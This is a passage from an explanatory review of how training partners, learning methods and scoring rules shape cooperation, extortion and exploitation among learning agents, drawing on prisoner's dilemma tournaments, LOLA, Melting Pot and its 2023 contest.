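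Small differences in the weight an agent gives to the other player's payoff can reverse the incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points, and the other player loses 3. With a weight of 0.64, that loss counts as 1.92 points, which is less than the gain, so the player does better by defecting. With a weight of 0.86, it counts as 2.58, so the player does better by cooperating. Training one player with each weight would therefore produce one exploiter and one cooperator, even though both have some concern for the other.

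Pant and Yu also ran a behavioural audit to see whether agents could gain from simple departures from cooperation. In one part, all agents contributed the same share of their resources, then one agent halved its contribution while the others kept theirs. Pant and Yu counted the result as exploitative if that agent gained and the others lost. They repeated the test with different trained policies, but got the same results each time because the actions were fixed. This part of the audit therefore measures only the environment's payoffs, not what agents learn there.

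The other part tested the timing of defection. One agent defected throughout, defected early, switched to defection late, defected in the last step, or gradually reduced its contribution over the final fifth of the run, while every other agent contributed half its resources. None of the 504 tests of a sudden late switch was exploitative. The gradual reduction benefited the defector and harmed the others in 6 of the 20 environments, but the gain was at most 0.41% of the baseline return. This is good evidence that these particular strategies gain little. Pant and Yu acknowledge that they did not test learned strategies, such as deceiving a partner after working out what kind of partner it is.

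### Training partners

An agent's best choice can depend on its partner, so even if the payoffs stay the same, what it learns depends on how often it meets each kind of partner in training.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its partner improves at the same rate. This is useful in chess, where a stronger opponent exposes more mistakes. But in a mixed-motive game, copies that start to defect give each other no reason to stop and no practice with partners that behave differently. Training against a population can provide that practice. Fictitious co-play, one of the methods in Coopetition-Gym, saves versions of the agents at different stages of training and uses them as partners.

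In the environments that centre on reciprocity, fictitious co-play earned an average of 97,195 points, compared with 28,840 for self-play. Most of this gap may come from the learning algorithm rather than from training with diverse partners. The self-play agents used an algorithm called PPO, and PPO agents that trained separately earned only 31,450 points.

Competition between groups can also teach cooperation within them. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), Liu, Lever and colleagues trained simulated footballers to play two against two, drawing team-mates and opponents from a population. The players began by moving at random, then all chased the ball, and eventually showed signs of coordinating with their team-mates. The game was zero-sum between teams, but team-mates who worked together were better at winning it. An auditor who looked only at the payoffs between teams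 would have missed the incentive to cooperate within them. The result does not suggest that the players would cooperate with an opponent if the rules made that worthwhile.

### Anticipating what a partner will learn

Many learning algorithms treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is learning too. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which accounts for the partner's next learning step. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy *x* to increase V₁(*x*, *y*), its expected return against the partner's current policy *y*. A LOLA agent instead adjusts *x* to increase V₁(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* is the predicted change in the partner's policy in response to *x*.

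In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner cooperates at random in half of the rounds earns an average of 3 points a round by always defecting, but only 2.25 by copying the partner's last move. An ordinary learner would therefore move towards defection.

A partner that learns earns more by cooperating less against a constant defector, but by cooperating more against a copier, because the copier returns each act of cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step of gradient ascent (moving in the direction that raises the partner's return fastest) lowers the partner's rate of cooperation to 30% against the defector and raises it to 90% against the copier. After that step, always defecting earns 2.2 points a round and copying earns 2.89. A LOLA agent can take this advantage into account before the partner has changed.

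Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to reciprocate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and so cooperated, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. But Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that methods like LOLA need an assumption about how the partner learns, which becomes inconsistent if the partner also anticipates the agent's learning. Other methods avoid this assumption by treating many of the partner's learning steps as one long game, but they need some agents to learn quickly and naively while others learn slowly.

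Look-ahead does not always change the outcome. In Coopetition-Gym's trust-based environments, LOLA and a basic learner without look-ahead both averaged 41,160 points, with the same spread of results. This exact match suggests that look-ahead had no effect there, perhaps because of how the software implements it. In the collective-action environments, however, LOLA scored more than twice as much as the basic learner.

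### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues aimed to get the benefits of anticipation from ordinary training just by varying the agents' partners. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple strategy drawn at random. Each simple strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they had. Under these conditions they learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard learning algorithm, A2C, and with a new one that predicts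 how the game will continue and favours moves with better predicted results.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the process into stages. They first trained agents only against the random strategies. The agents learned to identify a partner's strategy from its early moves and switch to the best reply within the same game. This is in-context learning, in which an agent adapts to what has happened so far without changing its neural network.

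An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted. An extortionate strategy rewards its partner for cooperating but keeps most of the benefit. For example, a player could cooperate with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after it defected and its partner cooperated, 0.3 after the reverse, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always defects against this player gets 0 points a round. A partner that always cooperates gets about 0.43, the most it can get, while the extortioner gets about 1.29. The partner does better than under mutual defection but much worse than under mutual cooperation, so whether we call this exploitation depends on which baseline we use.

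Weis and colleagues then froze one of the adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 points a round with the prediction-based algorithm and 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 1 point a round, so the agent trained with the prediction-based algorithm took a larger share of a smaller total.

Finally, they trained two extortionate agents against each other. Two agents following the fixed strategy in the example above would eventually get stuck in mutual defection and earn nothing. But these agents could adapt during a game, and each one's attempts at extortion pushed the other to cooperate more. Training then reinforced the moves that had led to higher rewards, so the agents became more cooperative from one game to the next.

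Two controls support this explanation. When the agents knew from the start which partner they faced, and so didn't need to work it out, they learned to defect against each other. They also ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learning agent. For the prediction-based algorithm, this second control also removed the simple strategies from the pretraining data, so it changed two things at once. The A2C agents had no pretraining, so their result is the cleaner test.

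All of this evidence comes from one game and small neural networks. Pairs of A2C extortioners trained against each other moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might learn to cooperate in the same way, because they also adapt in context and train on varied data, but the experiments did not test any language models.

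Partway through the mixed training, the agents often defected once they recognised a partner as a simple strategy that didn't reciprocate. An auditor who watched them play only each other would see cooperation, but might well see exploitation after pairing them with an unconditional cooperator.

### What the result depends on

The choice of learning algorithm can determine what an audit finds. Pant and Yu added a second action to the Samsung–Sony simulation, which let each firm claim more of the value they created together. They trained two algorithms under 25 combinations of settings, running each algorithm 30 times per combination. Independent soft actor-critic learned to claim more when claiming earned a higher reward. At one setting, its average claiming effort was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Independent PPO learned to claim nothing at most settings, and making it explore more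 did not help in the setting where Pant and Yu tried this. An auditor who used only PPO might have concluded that the simulation gave firms no reason to take from each other.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. In the reciprocity environments, PPO agents in self-play earned less than the 42,680 averaged by agents that chose at random. The PPO agents may have failed to learn the task, or they may have learned selfish behaviour that left them all with low earnings. To find out which, the auditor has to look at what the agents did and test whether any of them could have earned more by changing only its own policy.

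Random seeds, the numbers that set a run's starting conditions and chance events, also affect the results. When Pant and Yu added more seeds to their tests in a simulation of a platform and its developers, the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59% to 93%. For two algorithms, a statistical test indicated that the runs formed two separate groups. Some runs earned around 3,000 points and others more than 40,000, so the average described neither group. If agents cooperate in the high-earning runs but not in the low-earning ones, an auditor needs to report how often each outcome occurs.

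Sometimes training produces no usable result. In a simulation of the Apache open-source project, three algorithms broke down numerically in all 78 runs under the integrated and cooperative rewards, but completed 35 of 39 runs under the private reward. Anyone using only these algorithms could not compare what agents learn under the three rewards.

The table is also limited by the policies it includes. In all five collective-action environments, soft actor-critic agents earned between 0.62% and 1.29% more than the best policy that repeats the same action at every step. The margin is small, but it means that even a fine-grained search through constant policies can miss the most profitable behaviour. Training a new agent against the existing ones, with several algorithms and many seeds, is a better way to search, though it can still miss that behaviour.

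If a policy earns more by harming its partners than it could by leaving them alone, the simulation rewards exploitation, at least with those partners. Failing to find such a policy is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

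## How scoring and ranking rules decide which behaviour wins

Two scoring rules can produce opposite winners from the same play, so knowing what every agent earned is not enough to tell which did best.

Suppose three players play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, ten rounds per pair, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. The third always defects.

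The tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other in every round, so each gets 30 points from that match. Against the defector, a tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector gets 5 + 9 = 14. Each tit-for-tat player finishes with 39 points and the defector with 28, so tit-for-tat leads on points. But the defector has won the most matches, because it beat both tit-for-tat players and they drew with each other.

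If a second defector replaces one of the tit-for-tat players, the two defectors get 10 points each from their match. The totals are then 18 for tit-for-tat and 24 for each defector, so defection now leads on points too, although neither strategy has changed.

| | Tit-for-tat (two, with one defector) | Defector (one, with two tit-for-tat) | Tit-for-tat (one, with two defectors) | Defector (two, with one tit-for-tat) |
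|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total points, each | 39 | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Matches won | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Win rate, a draw counting as half | 25% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Own points minus opponents' points | −5 | +10 | −10 | +5 |
| Elo rating after these matches, starting from 1,500 | about 1,484 | about 1,531 | about 1,469 | about 1,516 |
| Group total | 106 | 106 | 66 | 66 |

If strategies are ranked by total points, the better one depends on the other two players. Against two defectors, defecting earns 20 points and tit-for-tat earns 18. Against two tit-for-tat players, defecting earns 28 and tit-for-tat earns 60. If strategies are ranked by win rate, defecting is better whoever the other players are.

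Elo, the rating system used in chess, also depends only on who won. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the predicted probability that a player rated *r* beats a player rated *q* as 1/(1 + 10^((*q* − *r*)/400)). After the match, the player's rating changes by a fixed step, 32 points in the table above, multiplied by the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus that probability. A 14–9 win therefore raises a rating as much as a 50–0 win. A 30–30 draw between cooperators counts the same as a 10–10 draw between defectors, so the rating does not reflect what the players gained by cooperating.

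According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), Elo is widely used to rank language models, including in LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers to the same prompt. A model gains rating by writing the answer people prefer. It can't make the other answer worse, so although the rating is relative, it doesn't reward harming anyone. If the same two models bargained with each other and the better deal counted as a win, the same formula would reward each for leaving the other with less.

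Ranking by total points can also reward harming a rival. In the first group, the two tit-for-tat players share first place. If one of them defected against the other in the last three rounds, it would get 28 points from that match instead of 30, and its partner would get 23. The defecting player would then hold first place alone with a total of 37, ahead of its partner with 32 and the third player with 28. When two players compete for a place, taking a point from the rival helps as much as gaining one, so a player can benefit from a move that lowers its own score if it lowers the rival's score more. This incentive weakens in a large field, because harming one rival doesn't help a player overtake the rest.

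Suppose a share *x* of a large population plays tit-for-tat, the rest defect, and strategies spread according to their average points per match. Tit-for-tat then averages 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) points and defection averages 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*), so tit-for-tat spreads once *x* is above 1/17, or about 6%. If strategies spread according to win rate instead, defection is ahead at every value of *x*. Everyone ends up defecting and earning 10 points a match instead of the 30 they could have earned. Developers who kept whichever agents won the most matches of this kind would select in the same way.

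### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for a tournament, which he reported in 1980. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes the design and reanalyses the scores. Fourteen entries and a program that moved at random each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself. The game used the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat came first with an average of 504 points a match, where constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600 and constant mutual defection 200. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs and a random number of rounds. Axelrod credited its success to four traits: it was nice (never defecting first), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

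Tit-for-tat can never outscore the player it is facing, so it ranks last by matches won. The program with the most wins, 12, came eleventh on points. Across the 15 programs, the correlation between rank by wins and rank by points was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors in their moves, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

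Tit-for-tat's lead on points also depended on which other programs had entered. The eight nice programs earned close to 600 points against each other, so their order depended mainly on how they did against two of the other programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Against one of these, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and the sixth-placed program only 200. Rapoport and colleagues then split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments and the original runner-up won 30%, but nice programs as a group won 99.7%. The reanalysis undermines the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for not defecting first, at least with these entrants and payoffs.

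Later researchers have used much larger fields. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the conditions tried. Results still depend on the entrants, even in a large field, because designers can fit a strategy to them. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) trained strategies against more than 170 known opponents, and the trained strategies all won standard tournaments against those opponents.

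### Extortion wins matches

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, derived the exact form of the extortionate strategies that Weis and colleagues' agents learned. An extortioner fixes the ratio between the two players' long-run gains over mutual defection, whatever its partner does. With the usual payoffs, mutual defection earns each player 1 point a round, so if the ratio is 3 to 1 and the partner averages 1 + *g* points, the extortioner averages 1 + 3*g*.

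One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only its partner cooperated, and 0 after both defected. Its partner scores highest by always cooperating, which earns the partner about 1.91 points a round and the extortioner about 3.73. Press and Dyson show that tit-for-tat is the limiting case with a factor of 1, in which both players gain equally.

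An extortioner never finishes behind its partner in the long run, so a rule that counts wins suits it well. On points, it depends on partners that give in. Tit-for-tat holds the two scores equal, and the only equal scores that also fit a factor of 3 are 1 point each. Two extortioners end up there as well. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, show how far apart the two rules are in a tournament of 204 strategies:

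| Strategy | Rank on points | Points per round | Share of matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 1 | 2.944 | 23% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.638 | 0% |
| Extortion with a factor of 2 | 200 | 1.821 | 85% |
| Constant defection | 203 | 1.808 | 93% |

The strategies that scored the most points had been trained to maximise their total score, and they cooperated with strong opponents but extorted weak ones. Scoring by total points therefore removes the reward for beating a partner as such, but still rewards exploiting any partner that allows it.

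Scoring by survival favours yet another mix of strategies. Extortioners do well head to head but badly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies that forgive defection replace them, according to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) measured how well 164 strategies could take over a population or resist takeover. The best invaders had been trained to maximise total payoff. The strategies that resisted best used a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which copies recognise each other. A test that scores agents by survival may therefore reward those that cooperate only with their own kind.

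Rewarding people for coming out ahead can also make them cooperate less. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had pairs of students play 49 rounds for money. Some pairs played for their earnings alone. In others, one player or either player could gain a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than their partner. Players without a bonus averaged about €11 for the whole game, so the bonus was large. With a bonus on offer, cooperation fell from 55% of moves to 35%, and mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to about 46%. Average earnings from the game itself fell by almost a fifth. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only once the bonus was added.

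Extortion can earn more than generosity even without a bonus. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, it did so when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

### Language models against 240 strategies

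Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, using Axelrod's payoffs. In the prompt, they described the game and its rewards, called the other player an opponent, and asked the model to choose whether to cooperate or defect based on the previous rounds. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew in advance, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pair played 20 times with different random seeds.

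The models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies and shifted towards defection against strategies that defected a lot. Their wins and their lead in points grew as the games went on. Singh and colleagues report an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round" and conclude that the models match or exceed the best classical strategies, such as tit-for-tat. But wins and leads cannot support that comparison, because tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of its opponent, and constant defection would also exceed it on both measures. A ranking by total points would have tested the claim, but the main results do not include one.

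The comparison with people is weaker still because it had only ten participants. Singh and colleagues write that people kept up more cooperation than the models in the long run, but their table shows the models cooperating more (81% against 79% with a fixed opponent, and 67% against 62% with one that changed strategy). The table also lists a payoff of 4.25 for the models at 81% cooperation. With these payoffs, cooperating earns at most 3 points a round and defecting at most 5, so a player that cooperates 81% of the time can average at most about 3.4. Either the payoffs are on another scale or the figures are wrong.

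### Duplicate opponents and tasks

An evaluator can change a ranking by entering the same agent several times, even though the extra copies add no new information about how it plays. In a group with two tit-for-tat players and *n* constant defectors, each tit-for-tat player earns 30 + 9*n* points and each defector earns 18 + 10*n*. Tit-for-tat leads with up to 11 defectors, ties with them at 12, and trails at 13 or more.

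Balduzzi and colleagues show that win-based ratings have the same weakness. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Their average results are equal, and no agent is better than the others. If the evaluator adds a copy of C, B ranks first because it now has two opponents that it usually beats, and A falls to last. Such cycles occur in practice. Among three Go programs that Balduzzi and colleagues examined, the first beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat the third every time, and the third beat the first in 60%. Duplicate tasks distort an average score similarly. If eight of a benchmark's ten tasks test the same kind of hard bargaining, the average mostly measures that kind of bargaining.

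Their remedy, Nash averaging, treats the results as a game between two imaginary evaluators, each picking the weighted mix of agents most likely to beat the other's. The method takes the Nash equilibrium of this game, or the most evenly spread one if there are several, and scores every agent by its average result against that mix. In the example, A, B and C get a third of the weight each. When a copy of C enters, the two copies share C's third, and all the agents still tie. When agents are tested on tasks, one evaluator picks agents and the other picks the tasks hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found the human player tied with the best programs, which suggests the set contained too many games that suited the programs.

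Nash averaging corrects for duplicates, but it doesn't change what counts as success. An agent with better than even odds against every other agent receives all the weight, as the constant defector would on win data from the first example. The evaluator also can't choose the weights, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may assess agents on only a few tasks and offers no way to give important tasks more weight. If every current model got full marks on a test of fair dealing, that test would never be among the hardest, and Nash averaging would normally give it no weight. A developer could then train a model that deals less fairly and see no change in its score until the evaluator recalculated the weights with the new model included.

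### Pooled scores

Scoring agents by their group's total removes the reward for taking from a partner, but it makes each agent's own contribution hard to see. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) compared reward rules within one test. Agents moved between nine cells, where one scripted character left positive rewards and another left negative ones. Under the competitive rule, agents in the same cell split its reward. Under the cooperative rule, every agent received the average of what they all collected.

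With three learning agents and one that moved at random, pooling rewards gave worse results than splitting, because the learners had trouble telling whose moves had earned the shared reward. Without the random agent, and with far more training, pooling gave slightly better results than splitting, though the gain varied across the three learning algorithms. In a contest between two teams that each pooled their rewards, usually one member of a team collected about 0.13 per step and the other almost nothing, even though both received the same reward.

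In the three-player example, scoring by group total likewise gives the defector 106, the same score as the players it exploited. An evaluator can measure an agent's contribution by replacing it and rerunning the matches. Replacing the defector with a third tit-for-tat player raises the total to 180, so the defector lowered the total by 74 points.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also suggest pooling rewards by a geometric mean, which for two players is the square root of the product of their payoffs. When one player defects against a cooperator, the ordinary average is 2.5, compared with 1 for mutual defection. The geometric mean is 0 because one of the payoffs is 0, so exploitation becomes the worst outcome for both players. Like the price of anarchy, though, the geometric mean depends on where zero is set. If every payoff were 10 points higher, the geometric mean would be about 12.2 for exploitation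 and 11 for mutual defection, so exploitation would again score higher.

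## Testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can score well under any scoring rule by relying on each other's habits. To test whether they can cooperate with anyone else, the evaluator has to pair them with partners they have never met. Melting Pot, a benchmark developed mainly at DeepMind, does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 games and more than 250 test situations, most of them mixed-motive.

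### The protocol

A Melting Pot test works like this:

1. A developer picks a game, which Melting Pot calls a substrate. It consists of the map, the objects and the rules, without any players.
2. The developer trains agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. These are the focal agents, the ones under test.
3. The benchmark's designers have already trained a set of background agents with particular habits. The focal agents never meet them in training.
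4. A scenario puts some focal agents and some background agents into the same game. In "resident" scenarios the focal agents are the majority, and in "visitor" scenarios they are the minority. They get no further training.
5. The score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents. The background agents' rewards do not count.

The designers give the background agents special rewards in training to shape their behaviour. When one reward can't produce the behaviour they want, the designers train several simple behaviours and write a short program to switch between them. They used this method to make an agent that cleans a river only while others are cleaning it.

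Because each game has its own scale, Agapiou and colleagues convert returns to scores between 0 for the worst agent and 1 for the best. If the worst agent earns 20 points and the best earns 120, a focal population that averages 70 scores 0.5. The worst agent is often one that moves at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", trained directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return. Despite the name, an exploiter does not necessarily leave others worse off, but it will learn to do so if that increases its return.

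### A game of Clean Up

In Clean Up, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they collect from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and stop growing past a certain level. Players can clean the river, but have to leave the orchard to do it, so each would rather pick apples while somebody else cleans. They can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

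In one scenario, six focal agents play with one background agent that cleans whenever at least two others are cleaning. If all six stay in the orchard, the background agent never cleans, and the apples run out. At least two focal agents therefore have to spend some time in the river. Apples grow fastest with two players cleaning at once, so most of the group can keep eating. A high score requires cooperation, but it doesn't depend on how the focal agents share the work. If two of them clean throughout and earn nothing while the other four earn 150 each, the score is 100, the same as if all six took turns and earned 100 each.

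The same game rewards different behavior depending on the partners. In another scenario, three of the players are background agents that never clean. The four focal agents have to do all the cleaning, and they score highest by cleaning together and getting back to the orchard before the free-riders have eaten everything. In a third scenario, two focal agents join five background agents that clean as long as enough others do. Once the cleaning has started, the five keep each other cleaning, and the focal agents can free-ride for the rest of the game.

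Agapiou and colleagues trained three standard learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than random in Clean Up. They also did best in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt games, but their average score across the whole benchmark was lower than that of the selfish agents. One reason is that, as described earlier, agents that pool their rewards can't tell whose actions earned them.

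### Does a high score mean cooperation?

Suppose three focal agents visit four background agents. With one policy, the focal agents earn 100 points each and the background agents earn 20 each. With another, the focal agents earn 90 each and the background agents earn 80 each. The second policy raises the total for all seven from 380 to 590, but the first gets the higher score because only the focal agents' points count.

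Whether the first policy is also the more profitable one depends on the scenario. Coins, a game for two players, shows this most clearly. Coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Suppose one coin of each colour appears at a time, and each player gets half of the coins that both are after. A player "cooperates" by taking only its own colour and "defects" by taking both:

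| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Coins is a prisoner's dilemma with seven scenarios. In four of them, the background agent punishes a focal agent that takes the wrong coins, so cooperating earns the most. In the other three, the background agent does the same thing whatever the focal agent does, so defecting earns the most. One of these three partners always cooperates, and the top score goes to an agent that defects against it, gaining half a point per pair of coins and reducing its partner's score by 1.5. Another always defects, and defecting against it is only self-defence. The ideal agent for the full set would work out whether its partner retaliates, cooperate if it does, and exploit it if it doesn't. The top-scoring strategies in the tournament of 204 behaved in much the same way.

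Other games have similar scenarios:

| Scenario | What the background agents do | What earns the focal agents most |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Take only their own colour | Taking every coin |
| Gift Refinements | Give away tokens, which triple in number when given, and ask for nothing back | Accepting gifts and returning none |
| Externality Mushrooms | Mostly eat green mushrooms, whose 2 points all players share | Eating red ones, whose 1 point goes to the eater alone, whenever there are any |
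| Clean Up | Clean the river and rarely eat | Eating and never cleaning |

Agapiou and colleagues write that the best strategy in the mushroom scenario lets the visitor "exploit the background cooperators". In Clean Up, by contrast, free-riding gives the visitors the most points and, according to Agapiou and colleagues, also produces the highest total for everyone. The altruistic background agents hardly eat any apples, so if the visitors also spent their time cleaning, more apples would go to waste. An auditor who scored agents by how often they cleaned would therefore give the visitors a low score for the behavior that helps the group most.

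In Commons Harvest, the score can reward agents for shutting others out. Apples grow back only near other apples, so a patch never recovers once players strip it bare. In one version, some apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, and the designers wrote the scenarios assuming that the best approach is to keep everyone else out and harvest slowly. They note that agents could take turns instead and earn just as much in total with less inequality. The lower inequality would not raise their score, because the score doesn't depend on how the rewards are divided.

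Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal return over the total return of all players partly because the total is always zero in zero-sum games. For practical uses they suggest two secondary measures, the background agents' average return and the inequality among them. These would reveal the exploitation in Coins, where the partner's return falls from 1 to −0.5 per pair of coins when the focal agent stops cooperating. But a low background return is not always evidence of exploitation, since the altruists in Clean Up earn little whatever the focal agents do. To check, an evaluator could run the scenario again with a different focal population and see whether the background agents do better.

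The conversion to a 0–1 scale can also mislead. In Coins, random play loses both players so many points that any other policy looks good. If random play earned −300, mutual defection 0 and the best agent tested 15, then mutual defection would score 0.95. Agapiou and colleagues report that all their trained agents got high converted scores in Coins, although none had learned to cooperate. In several other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play, so the top of the scale was too low. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the trained ones because, unlike them, it stayed out of the way of a competent background chef.

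### The 2023 contest

In 2023, more than 600 people took part in a public contest that researchers ran on four of these games: Clean Up, a prisoner's dilemma for eight players, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players do best if they all plant berries of the same colour, but they disagree about which colour. In Territory, nine players claim walls that earn them points, and a player hit twice by another's beam is permanently removed. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as measuring "cooperative intelligence", meaning how well an agent achieves its own goals while also raising the total payoff of all the players, across many environments and kinds of partner.

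They chose scenarios in which an agent could pursue its goals and promote social welfare at the same time. But the ranking used only the focal return, so it did not penalize agents that earned their points without promoting social welfare. The 22 practice scenarios included a prisoner's dilemma against unconditional cooperators, who are profitable to betray, and a version of Territory in which the other players did nothing.

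During the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents. The 23 that reached the final faced 51 scenarios they had not seen, for 80 episodes each. Eight of them beat the best earlier baseline agent. Their methods included reinforcement learning with adjusted rewards, imitation of other agents, and training on a shared reward.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed, without using any learning. In Territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of moves, so they could identify any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a background agent. Some prisoner's dilemma strategies use the same kind of "handshake" to recognise their own copies. The team's agents then took over walls that were unclaimed or belonged to background agents, broke into other areas after 70 steps, and tried to get background agents within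 range of their beams while staying out of range themselves.

In Clean Up, the winning agents first lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples. The cleaners switched to picking apples once they had seen enough other players in the water. When the background agents were ones that clean if others do, the winning agents therefore started the cleaning and then left it to them. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, and it may well have produced more apples for everyone than if nobody had started cleaning.

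Training on a shared reward did not prevent hostility to outsiders either. One team trained its agents on the sum of their rewards, but also gave them hand-written strategies for distinguishing each other from background agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team wanted its agents to cooperate with each other, but to defect against everyone else or cooperate with them only weakly. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents were supposed to recognise each other by turning blue, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, and the agents did poorly.

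After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues checked how the background agents had fared. When a team's focal agents earned high returns, the background agents often earned low ones, and the problem was worst with hand-written rules. In one Territory episode, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then divided the territory peacefully between themselves. This would count as successful cooperation if judged only by how the focal agents treated each other.

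The top two teams owed their ranking to strong results in a few games. They did very badly in others, and the winner was among the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma. The ranking was still fairly solid. The teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when the organisers discarded the best and worst quarter of the episodes, although the gaps shrank. More episodes would therefore not have fixed the contest, because the problem was what it measured.

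Trivedi and colleagues had expected that learning agents would not take advantage of the difference between focal and background players, but had not anticipated that people would write rules that did. They concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game, used several measures of social welfare, and made the final scenarios less like the practice ones. They planned to apply these lessons the following year in a contest for agents built on language models. The contest would use Concordia, a system for simulating agents in physical, social or digital settings.

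### Separating the score into abilities

An average score can't show why an agent did well. For example, it may have been good at reciprocating or quick at picking apples. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these explanations with a measurement layout, a statistical model that infers an agent's abilities from its scores and each task's demands.

The contest organisers had labelled each final scenario by which of 16 demands it made. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a task harder. This left seven: being a visitor, meeting prosocial newcomers, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

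For each contest entry, the model estimates seven abilities and a "base chance", all between 0 and 1. It predicts the entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand a scenario can make. Each number is the entry's ability to meet that demand if the scenario makes it, and the base chance otherwise. Because the model multiplies these numbers, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

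The winning team's best entry had a base chance of 0.837, so with no demands its predicted score is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. (The scale runs from the lowest to the highest score in the data.) An entry from a lower-ranked team, labelled Team 4, had a base chance of 0.811. Multiplying out the published estimates for both entries gives these predictions:

| Demand in the scenario | Winning team: ability | Winning team: predicted score | Team 4: ability | Team 4: predicted score |
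|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.29 | – | 0.23 |
| Being a visitor | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

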